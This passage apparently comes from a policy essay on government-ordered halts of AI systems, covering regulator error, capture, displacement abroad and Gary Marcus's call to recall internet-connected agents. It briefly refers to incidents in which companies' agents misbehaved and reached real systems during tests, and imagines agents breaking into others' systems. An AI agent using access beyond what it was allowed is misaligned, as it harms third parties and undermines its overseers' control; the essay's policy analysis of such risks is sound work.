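Regulators often know less about AI systems than the companies do, so they will halt some harmless ones. The calculations above show that many mistaken halts can be worth accepting if an accident would be terrible and each halt is short. But regulators may let halts run too long, because the public will blame them for an accident but seldom for keeping a useful service off. Having orders lapse after 60 days unless the regulator renews them with new evidence would reduce this problem, as would compensating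 companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

Established companies may also use the rules to keep out competitors. Guerreiro and colleagues call this risk of regulatory capture significant, although their model leaves it out. The risk depends partly on what the order stops. A rule that requires approval for new models protects companies that already have models on sale, while an order to switch off running systems hurts those companies most. A law that checks new models strictly but rarely applies to old ones deserves suspicion, and Europe's lenient treatment of older systems somewhat fits this description. Lower fines for small companies help newcomers, but as the example of the €300,000 limit shows, they can also make an order ineffective.

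Displacement abroad is a serious objection when the order covers only part of the market. Suppose six of the ten deployers are in a country that orders a halt and the other four elsewhere. If none of the work moves, the chance of an accident falls from 18.3% to 7.8%. If 80% of the six deployers' work moves abroad at the same hazard per task, the chance falls only to 16.3%. The country can limit this displacement by also forbidding its own businesses to use the foreign systems. If that cuts displacement to 20%, the chance is 10.0%. The AI Act works partly this way, because an authority can keep a system off its national market wherever the provider is based. The authority can't stop a foreign company from running the system for customers elsewhere, and an accident there may still do damage at home.

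### Should governments recall internet-connected agents?

On 10 October 2026 the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for a mandated halt much broader than any so far. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that the US government should temporarily recall these agents until companies can fix them, as it would recall cars whose brakes don't work. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, he concluded that current agents can't be trusted. He also quoted David Robinson, who had recently left an AI company, as saying that the industry's internal controls fell far short of what people expect of a nuclear power station. Marcus dismissed the administration's request for more disclosure as too weak.

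An order for every company to halt its agents would partly suit this problem, because agents from several companies have misbehaved, much of the possible harm falls on third parties, and a company that withdrew its agents alone would lose customers to the rest. Providers host many of these agents, so they could switch them off quickly, and an authority could check that they had.

The comparison with brakes is weaker for ending the recall. Mechanics know how to repair brakes and test them afterwards, but there is no agreed test for whether an agent will stay within its instructions, so a recall "until they can be fixed" could last for years. The known damage has also been small so far. That doesn't rule out a recall, since an 11% chance of a serious fault could justify a halt in the running example, but customers may lose far more from a general recall than deployers earn. The category is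 also hard to define, and might include a coding assistant that downloads a software library or a hospital's agent that looks up drug interactions.

A bigger problem is that removing agents from the market would not stop the companies' own tests, training and internal work, where many of the incidents happened. It also would not affect copies of models whose weights are already public.

A narrower order would fit the evidence better. It could forbid every laboratory to give agents live internet access during training and internal tests until an outside evaluator had confirmed that the agents couldn't reach real systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps of this kind by the end of October, so they would have relatively little left to change. The order would also bind their rivals and stop either company from quietly restoring access when it fell behind. For agents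 already on sale, an authority could start by requiring tests and suspend any agent that failed. Marcus could fairly object that a disaster might come first, and the case for his broader recall would become much stronger if ordinary customers' agents began breaking into other people's systems.
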